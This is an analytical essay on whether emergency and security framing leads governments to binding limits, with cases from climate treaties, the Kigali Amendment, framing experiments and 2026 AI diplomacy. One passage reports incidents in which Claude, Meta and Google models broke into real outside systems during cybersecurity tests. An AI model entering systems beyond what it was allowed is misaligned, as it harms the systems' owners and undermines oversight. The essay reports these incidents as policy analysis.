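COVID-19 makes it harder to argue that emergency framing reliably helps, though it doesn't refute the claim that such framing is necessary. The comparison with Chernobyl is imperfect, since reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up vaccines its voters want. Urgency may have led governments to negotiate in 2021, but it did not resolve their conflict of interest over vaccines.

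### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues apply the lesson of these episodes to AI, where they argue that negotiations on binding global rules are deadlocked. The United States and China each put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules, and private companies have far more money and expertise than regulators. Governments also disagree about basic facts. They argue that rapid progress may therefore require a crisis, which would weaken vetoes and make it harder for governments to do nothing.

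It therefore recommends drafting agreements in advance. Governments would first settle the core of a text, including its scope, main obligations and methods of enforcement. They would write it in modules so that after a financial failure, for example, they could use the relevant parts without adopting rules on weapons. Existing bodies would carry it out where possible. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, for which the United States had a full draft years before governments agreed in 2016. ICAO's lawyers had likewise prepared a hijacking treaty before the attacks of September 1970.

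The deadlock that makes the proposal attractive could also block it, because if Washington and Beijing won't accept inspections now, they may not agree on a draft that contains them either. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that governments can discuss a text without committing themselves to it, and can leave the hardest questions until later. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 support the first point, since they were not binding. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk in the second, since its negotiators also postponed the hardest question and are still arguing about it.

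Rules that governments make after a crisis may also be too narrow. In 1986 they addressed Moscow's silence, which had angered its neighbours, but not reactor safety. They adopted a binding convention on safety only in 1994, and it relies on national reports and peer review, with no penalties. A draft prepared in advance could reduce this problem by reminding ministers of dangers that the latest disaster did not involve. It could also tempt them to adopt a text that doesn't fit. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that crisis rules can be badly designed, and that poorer countries had little say over the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They still recommend giving trusted authorities emergency powers to bypass obstacles, subject to democratic accountability. Critics of securitization would ask who holds those authorities to account while the crisis lasts.

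The evidence that crises produce agreements is also weaker than it looks. None of the three crises that the Chatham House paper examines in detail has yet brought a new worldwide treaty into force. The 2008 crash led to the Basel III banking standards, which bind banks only through national law. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 produced little international governance, and the paper treats COVID-19 as a failure. Chernobyl supports the claim better, but the paper mentions it only briefly.

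Choosing cases because they are famous disasters can also easily lead researchers to conclude that governments need a catastrophe before they act. Suppose researchers could list 120 comparable situations in which a technology posed a danger. A disaster occurred in 20 of them, and 6 of those led to a treaty. Of the 100 without a disaster, 15 led to a treaty. A disaster would then double the chance of a treaty, from 15% to 30%, yet 15 of the 21 treaties would have come without one. Anyone who studied only the disasters would miss those 15.

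The Option Space partly avoids this mistake by including shocks that produced no treaty, such as Three Mile Island. But it chose well-documented cases often mentioned in debates about AI, and it counts the ozone hole as a warning shot although negotiators deliberately kept it out of their formal talks. It also acknowledges that governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster. Both treaties restrict military activity, and the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

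## Climate change: emergency language and the limits that followed

No single accident put climate change on the international agenda. Governments have negotiated over it since the early 1990s, and people have described the danger in many ways during that time. Global limits loosened as the language grew stronger, which is the opposite of what one would expect if emergency framing produced binding limits.

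| Year | Emergency and security language | Limits on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | A conference in Toronto ranks the possible consequences second only to nuclear war | None |
| 1992 | | The UN climate convention sets an aim but no binding targets |
| 1997 | | The Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for industrialized countries |
| 2007 | The UN Security Council holds its first debate on climate change | |
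| 2015 | Governments call climate change an urgent threat | The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target |
| 2016 | An Australian city makes the first climate emergency declaration | The Kigali Amendment sets binding limits on one group of gases |
| 2019–21 | Declarations multiply, and Russia vetoes a Security Council resolution | No new global limits |

### From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

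The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of 5% below the 1990 level (Grundmann 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*). A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. If it emitted 10 million tonnes too much, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. But this penalty worked only if the country accepted a target for the next period. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew from the Protocol. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no target for the second period. The United States never ratified the Protocol. Months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries.

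Governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009. Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a pledge and renew it every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet it. The language had meanwhile become stronger, and in Paris governments called climate change an "urgent and potentially irreversible threat".

The Kyoto Protocol is a possible counterexample to the claim that binding limits need emergency framing. Between 1987 and 1992, people tried to present climate change as a threat to humanity's existence, and *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* counts those attempts as failures. If that is right, governments accepted binding targets five years after most of them had declined to treat the problem as an emergency. Kyoto is a weaker counterexample than ozone, though, because the United States, then the largest emitter, never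 ratified it, and Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions because its industry had collapsed after 1990.

### The Security Council and the emergency declarations

Britain brought climate change to the Security Council in April 2007. Pacific island states, which rising seas may make uninhabitable, then got the General Assembly to request a report on the security implications. The 2009 report called climate change a "threat multiplier", according to Climate Diplomacy. That phrase describes a condition that makes other dangers worse, which is closer to what Corry calls risk than to a claim about survival.

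Even this milder language divided the Council. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2021) explains that China, India and Russia saw climate change as mainly a development issue and thought it belonged in UN bodies with more expertise and a broader membership. Security Council Report also notes that Argentina, speaking for the main group of developing countries, raised similar concerns in a 2011 debate. Governments without a veto had reason to worry about who would gain power if climate change became a security matter.

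On 13 December 2021, Russia vetoed what would have been the UN Security Council's first resolution devoted to climate and security. PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* reports that 12 of the 15 Council members voted for it and 113 UN members supported it. India voted against and China abstained. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) describes the draft as a modest text that mostly asked the UN to analyse how climate change contributes to instability. Even if this attempt to frame climate change as a security issue had succeeded, the resolution would not have set binding limits on any country's emissions.

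Emergency declarations spread much further. The first came from Darebin, a city in Australia, in 2016. *The exponential growth of local Climate Emergency declarations* (2019), by the American campaign group The Climate Mobilization, counted 413 local governments that had made declarations by 22 March 2019, up from a handful a year earlier. The group counted 1,904 declarations by March 2021, and a more recent tally by another campaign, Climate Emergency Declaration, lists 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries.

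Most of these are local councils, which can't bind a state. Stacey's *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations* places the declarations between an emergency measure and political rhetoric. They may still have had practical effects. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* cites a study of 300 local declarations that found no sign of the suspension of rules that critics of securitization fear. After declaring an emergency, councils had instead started to manage climate change as a risk by considering it in ordinary planning and policy.

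### Why the sequence does not prove harm

Weak limits may well have led to the emergency language, rather than the other way around, because campaigners had more reason to speak of an emergency as emissions kept rising. Strong language and weak limits would then appear together in these dates even if the language had no effect on the limits.

The negotiations also changed in ways that had little to do with language. Kyoto set targets only for industrialized countries. By 2015 China emitted more than the United States, and an agreement without the big developing economies would have achieved little. Many of them refused binding targets. President Obama's negotiators could not accept them either, because the Senate would almost certainly have rejected a treaty that included them. In the last hours of the Paris talks, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence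 on rich countries' emission targets. Governments got nearly universal membership by asking less of each member. They would probably have had to choose between broad membership and binding targets whatever they called the problem.

Some national and regional limits did follow emergency declarations. Britain's Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and the next month the government put a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. The European Parliament did the same that November, declaring a climate emergency, and in 2023 the European Union tightened its members' binding national targets. These cases fit the claim that emergency framing helps, but they don't establish it, because Britain had asked its official advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, before the wave of declarations, and EU members had already had binding targets for years.

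### The climate regime in 2026

The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the country is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027. Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) adds that Washington has abandoned its pledge to cut emissions. No other government has penalized the United States for leaving.

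The remaining pledges are far too small to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming to 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme now considers a breach of that limit unavoidable. Even keeping the overshoot to the lowest level it considers possible would require cutting emissions by 45% from the 2025 level of 58.4 billion tonnes by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and finds that collective action has stalled for five years.

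The annual climate conference, held in Antalya in November, ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries objected to the lack of progress on money. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel wording. They write for Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, but both accounts describe a conflict over who should give up what, which a shared sense of urgency would not settle.

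Some pressure now comes from courts. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to address climate change, and in May 2026 the General Assembly backed that opinion by 141 votes to 8 (Tandon, 2026, *DeBriefed 22 May 2026*). Advisory opinions are not binding, but national courts can issue binding judgments, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 2019 when it ordered its government to cut emissions by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. LSE's *Global Trends Summary* (2026) counts 249 new climate cases in 2025. A lawsuit also helped push the Reagan administration towards the Montreal Protocol.

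### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016, ten months after the Paris conference, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to set binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026), industrialized countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. allAfrica reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

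Governments have mostly kept to the limits so far. A July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's note reports that all but one industrialized party had met their first targets, which included a 40% cut by 2024. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

Framing can't explain much of the difference between Paris and Kigali, because the same governments were dealing with the same problem less than a year apart. The Kigali negotiations also included security language. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told negotiators in July 2016 that their work was as important as the fight against Islamic State. But the talks had taken seven years and dealt largely with schedules, costs and equipment.

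The availability and quality of substitutes probably explain more. Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, but some worked less well in very hot places. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia therefore got a later schedule, with a freeze in 2028 and an 85% cut by 2047. This difference is better evidence than a comparison between two treaties, because the limits varied with the quality of the substitutes while the agreement, institution and framing stayed the same.

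The amendment also required governments to give up much less than a binding limit on carbon dioxide would. A fairly small group of chemical companies makes HFCs, whereas people in every country burn fossil fuels and whole economies depend on selling them. HFC emissions in 2020 were equivalent to only about 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The amendment should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050, which is a lot for one agreement but only about 16 months of all greenhouse gas emissions at the 2025 rate.

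The existing institution also helped. The Protocol already had a fund for developing countries, expert panels and restrictions on trade with non-members. The climate convention has nearly as many members but no comparable trade penalty. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, and failed again at Antalya, so a few objectors can hold up a decision. It is impossible to say how much the Protocol's institution contributed on its own, because substitutes were also cheaper and producers fewer.

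### Two explanations of why ozone and climate diverged

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann attributes the difference to the kind of problem each treaty addressed. A "tame" problem has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. A "wicked" problem has no agreed solution or test of success, so governments can only manage it. He considers ozone depletion tame because five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, substitutes were cheap, and everyone knew the goal was to get chlorine out of the stratosphere. He considers climate change wicked because energy, transport, housing and farming all contribute to it, and each proposed remedy has its own opponents.

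Grundmann suggests dividing climate change into smaller problems that governments could solve separately, and the Kigali Amendment on HFCs is a good example. But he makes the ozone problem look tamer than it was. He writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty, although China and India stayed out until they were offered money. Electronics companies also thought CFC-113 was irreplaceable until the treaty gave them a reason to look for a substitute. A problem may therefore look tame partly because governments have already regulated it.

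The cost of substitutes can't be the whole explanation either. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* argued that the Montreal Protocol was no model for climate policy because fossil fuels had no affordable substitute (Physics Today, *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories*, 2015). Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since then, but governments have still not returned to binding global targets. Cheap electricity does not immediately replace a steel furnace or compensate a country that depends on oil exports.

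In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), Sheldon Ungar argues that scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the American drought of 1988 frightened people, and that concern faded along with the drought. Ungar, who called the ozone hole a "hot crisis", adds in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* that people without scientific training could understand the ozone threat, while climate change remained too complicated for most of them.

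Public attention is a poor predictor of binding limits. Millions of people joined climate protests in 2019, but no binding global target followed. Governments agreed on the Kigali limits on HFCs when few people had heard of these chemicals.

### What experiments on the public have found

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested whether stronger words change minds by showing people news tweets that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the term used had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies or intended political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible.

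Larger samples gave similar results. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Rinscheid and Fesenfeld, 2021) reports framing experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, in which stressing urgency was not enough to increase support for climate policies. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) describes a survey of 5,137 Americans in which "crisis" and "emergency" did not increase sense of urgency or support for policies. The familiar terms "climate change" and "global warming" worried people more.

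Security framing has done no better. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson presented climate change to Americans as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment. The framing had no overall effect on how important participants thought climate policy was.

Health framing has a somewhat better record. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 7,500 adults compared pairs of messages and said which made them more supportive of climate policy. Health messages did better than environmental, economic or migration ones. Four of five studies that compared a health message with an unrelated message or none found that the health message raised support. But Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, found that a health message divided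 American liberals and conservatives more than an economic one did.

Framing can have a real but very small effect. *Factors and framing effects in support for net zero policies* tested climate, health and economic arguments for eight policies on nearly 2,800 people in Britain. Framing made a statistically significant difference for three of the policies. The largest effect, on subsidies for electric cars, accounted for 1.5% of the variation in people's answers. For a levy on frequent flyers, average support was 3.90 with no argument and 3.94 with the health argument, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. The result for sustainable pensions (p = 0.008) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight policies, which requires a p-value below 0.00625.

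These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a campaign can win over the public just by changing its vocabulary. They are much weaker evidence about treaties. Most of them measure the effect of reading a message once on people who have already heard about climate change for years, so they can't rule out that decades of alarm changed opinion. They also test framing on the public rather than on the officials who approve treaties. Emergency framing could persuade a president even if it doesn't persuade voters. If it does persuade voters, a senator from a coal state could still vote the same way.

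The American ratification of the Kigali Amendment shows how loose the connection can be. In September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, more than the required two-thirds. Chemical and air-conditioning companies had lobbied for it because they were already selling substitutes for HFCs, and a 2020 law already required American cuts in HFCs. Most voters probably had no opinion on the subject.

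## AI agreements so far, and how they were framed

As with climate change, governments have put much of their strongest language about AI into nonbinding documents. The binding rules mostly use ordinary terms from product safety and human rights, and they exclude military uses.

| Instrument | Framing | Legal force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm | None | Study shared risks and keep meeting |
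| EU AI Act, 2024 | Product safety and fundamental rights | Binding within the EU | Assess and document risky systems, and ban a few uses |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify | Assess and reduce harm to rights |
| US-China understandings, 2026 | Shared risks and benefits, and human control | No published treaty | Hold talks, set up an incident channel, keep humans involved in military decisions |
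| White House accord, September 2026 | Corporate oversight | Voluntary | Set up company safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Loss of human control | Not yet negotiated | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks |

### A declaration, a law and a treaty

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again. They called understanding the risks better "especially urgent", but they did not ask for exceptional measures. The declaration shows that rivals will sign a warning together, but not whether they would accept limits, since nobody at Bletchley asked them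 to.

Softer language did not reliably bring more agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. One of Britain's complaints was that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, treats AI much as European law treats medical devices. A company must assess and document a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, before selling it. The Act limits governments as well as companies, because it bans some uses and restricts how police use live facial recognition in public. It also places extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also impose an access sanction, like the EU's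 ban on unsafe airlines, by ordering a model off the European market, wherever its maker is based.

The EU AI Act is a binding limit that governments adopted through ordinary regulation. But the EU already had a legislature, a court and a single market, and its members are not military rivals. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it hardly tests the narrower claim about military technology.

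The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the organization. No signatory ratified it in the first year. The convention requires parties to assess how AI could harm human rights and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build most of the advanced AI. The United States signed in 2024, but with these exclusions the treaty would have placed few restrictions on its competition with China.

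### What the United States did with security powers

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the order as built around cybersecurity and notes that it rejects mandatory licensing.

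The government was less restrained in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

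This episode is the best evidence in AI that security powers can produce a restriction quickly. No treaty in the earlier cases took a product off the market within days. But the restriction bound a company, and the government that imposed it could lift it at any time. No state gave up anything, and no foreign developer had to stop. Officials also did not need to persuade the public that there was an emergency, because export controls were already law. Aviation regulators similarly already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

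Critics of securitization would also find the secrecy that followed familiar. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Other governments could hardly base an agreement on it without knowing what it required.

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name may not be emergency framing, even though "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams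 and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord places no duty on any state, though after what happened in June the companies may not regard their commitments as entirely voluntary.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". That month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, a third-party threat that both governments can fear.

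In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The convention that followed Chernobyl specified both.

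The two governments also gave the arrangement different names. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, called it an AI Dialogue. The texts were otherwise nearly identical, so the governments evidently didn't need a common name to agree on a meeting.

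The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told an interviewer afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the restrictions. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

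If the understanding holds, it will be the closest the two main AI powers have come to limiting a military use of AI. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector could see that a weapons system had a button for human approval, but not whether an officer had time to think before pressing it.

Xi used more humanity-centred language than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs, and in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI. Sears might see these as two competing security narratives. But Stalin also endorsed strict international control in 1946 while he was building an atomic bomb, so Xi's speeches alone are not enough evidence of what China would accept.

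### Two studies of how governments talk about AI

One explanation for the weak agreements is that governments use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 terms, then scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 means they never appear apart.

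In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), meaning how well a system performs under stress. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that governments can't coordinate by adjusting technical details if they are regulating different things.

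The European result is solid because "safety" and "health" shared 715 windows. The American result is much weaker. In the study's tables, "robustness" and the next closest word, "reliability", each appear in only 15 windows, the number that a single use produces when a 15-term window moves forward one term at a time. The claim that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore seems to rest on one use of each word. "Harm" shared 147 windows with "safety" but scored lower because it also appeared often elsewhere.

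Guo and Zhang also go too far in saying that their findings undermine explanations based on rivalry. Two governments can regulate chatbots for different domestic reasons and still compete for the same chips. Their study does show why a joint statement about "safety" may conceal disagreement. A Tsinghua University scholar goes further in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), arguing that warnings fail to produce cooperation because states compete to define the risk. In this account, the American focus on the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable, while Europe's focus on ethics makes its regulatory experience an advantage.

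There is some evidence that countries are converging on narrower questions. GCSP reports that South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face those duties but fall below the South Korean reference point. Negotiators can settle a difference like that more easily than a disagreement about what safety means. However, GCSP's article promotes a proposal for a global compact and counts voluntary company frameworks alongside laws as signs of agreement.

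The other study, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), looks at whether people in the United States describe AI as a threat or as a risk. The researchers labelled passages in 25 statements from government bodies, scientific organizations and the press with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and examined which codes occurred together. They treated an identifiable enemy and calls for urgent action as signs of threat-based language, and underlying causes and conventional regulation as signs of risk-based language.

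Government bodies framed AI in very different ways. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Scientists mostly spoke of danger to humanity, but the study classifies their statements in different ways. It classifies a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based. It classifies statements from a series of international scientific dialogues as risk-based because they asked for research and prudent governance, even though they also warned of existential danger.

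These results fit Corry's distinction between threats and risks well, but a government's vocabulary is an imperfect guide to what it does. Biden's order used the language of risk, but part of its legal force came from a security power. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk-based language favours lasting cooperation, but their study can't show this because it compares statements, not the agreements that followed them. They write that reporting rules can come from normal politics, but concede that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. No country has built such a system, so this is a prediction about how much governments will accept without an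 emergency.

### Aschenbrenner and his critics

Sears counted AI as a macrosecuritization failure. Scientists had warned that it could endanger humanity, but the great powers mostly treated it as a source of national strength. He completed his dissertation in 2023, before governments adopted any of the instruments described here.

The following year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the case for the national narrative in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must build it before China does. He also addressed the danger from AI itself, arguing that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe and that the United States could offer its rivals a deal once it was clearly winning.

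Aschenbrenner thought an earlier safety treaty would be unstable. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it would also realize that it could decide which country dominated the world. If a lead of a few months might be permanent, each government would be strongly tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating.

Critics who draw on Sears reply that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. They argue that once leaders believe survival requires supremacy, they are unlikely to give up some of their lead to be cautious. They note that the United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. They also worry that a government about to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres. They would rather present uncontrolled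 AI as the common enemy, which would allow for a pause or a joint project.

Defenders of Aschenbrenner answer that states respond to incentives, and that his critics wrongly treat the issue as a choice between narratives. They argue that a government that stands to gain lasting dominance will want it whether or not an essayist calls AI a matter of national security.

In the original prisoner's dilemma example, a state that broke the limit alone gained 1. Suppose instead that breaking an AI treaty gains a state 10, because the lead is decisive, and that the penalty for getting caught is 12. Inspectors would then need a better than 83% chance of catching a violation (10 ÷ 12). If the lead is only temporary and worth 2, a 17% chance is enough. The penalty must also take effect before the cheater has won, which would be very difficult if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI will advance.

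The incentives argument is therefore correct that a new vocabulary can't stabilize a treaty if cheating really would bring permanent dominance. But nobody knows how long a lead would last, so governments act on their beliefs about it, which essays like Aschenbrenner's are meant to influence. Incentives may also favour restraint, because a lead is worth less to both governments if each expects the other to use force rather than let it win. Even if a treaty would be unstable, racing may not be the best alternative, because governments could still regulate their own companies in the ordinary way.

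Events since then don't clearly favour either side. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and American chip controls have continued to tighten, much as the critics feared. But in June 2026 the American government used security powers to hold back an American company's best models, which a state that cared only about winning would not do.

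Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells help reconcile these events by arguing that the effect of national securitization depends on which threat a government has in mind. If it fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, it may restrict what its companies' models can do in biology, which protects other countries too. Even a measure against a rival can have wider benefits, since protecting a model from Chinese spies also keeps it from criminals. But if a government mainly fears falling behind its rivals, the sense of threat pushes it to develop AI faster.

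### The incidents of 2026

The first AI incidents that could seriously be considered a shock also came in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

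The US-China incident channel and the White House accord both followed within three weeks of Anthropic's last disclosure. The incidents may have helped produce them, but Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks in May, before Anthropic's first disclosure. The incidents also caused far less visible harm than Chernobyl, and affected governments did not demand a treaty. Negotiators had models for a reporting duty if they had wanted one. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and a New York law sets a deadline of about 72 hours.

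Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the wider danger in terms closer to emergency framing. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The international principles Burnham has proposed would not bind states unless governments turned them into law or attached a penalty.

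Strong language can also accompany modest requests. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, asks the two governments for shared tests of dangerous behaviour, cooperation against malicious groups and more academic exchange. The governments could do all of this without accepting a binding limit, so even complete success would not test whether binding cooperation requires emergency framing.

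In three years of agreements, warnings of catastrophe have not been sufficient to produce a binding global limit on AI, but that is too short a period to show that such warnings don't work or that they do harm. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the discovery that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the NPT came ten years after Ireland's first proposal on nuclear proliferation, so both efforts would have looked like failures after three years.

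## What the cases share, and which of those features AI has

Governments have warned of catastrophe both in cases where they later agreed to firm limits and in cases where they failed to agree, so other features must explain much of the difference in outcomes.

| Case | Framing | Shock | Problem | Binding limit or duty | Why states complied, or didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Mostly risk | Antarctic ozone hole | Collaboration | Cuts in CFCs | Trade ban, substitutes and, later, a fund |
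| Aviation safety, from 1944 | Mostly risk | Crashes, before later enforcement | Coordination on procedures, collaboration on oversight | Standards, unless a state opts out | Loss of access to airspace |
| Internet protocols | Technical | None | Coordination | None | Networks that deviate cut themselves off |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Security and emergency | Hiroshima | Collaboration | None | No agreement |
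| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Security | Cuban missile crisis | Collaboration | Promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | Inspections, control of supplies and great-power pressure |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Security | None | Collaboration, for states that wanted the weapons | Full ban | No inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear accident warnings, 1986 | Risk | Chernobyl | Collaboration at low cost | Duty to warn neighbours | Large releases are hard to hide |
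| Kyoto and Paris, 1997 and 2015 | Increasingly emergency | None | Collaboration | Targets under Kyoto, mostly procedures under Paris | Weak penalties or none |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Mostly risk | None | Collaboration | Cuts in HFCs | Substitutes, trade restrictions and a fund |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Emergency | COVID-19 | Collaboration | None yet | Not in force |

### What the ordinary agreements had in common

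The clearest successes without security framing are the limits on CFCs and HFCs and the safety rules for airlines. In all three, officials could measure or inspect what they were regulating, and only a few producers or gatekeepers had to act. Substitutes kept the cost down, or firms gained something by complying. States that stayed out or fell short risked losing access to a market or an airspace. Governments took advice from technical bodies they mostly trusted, and the rules either covered products of little military value or exempted military use.

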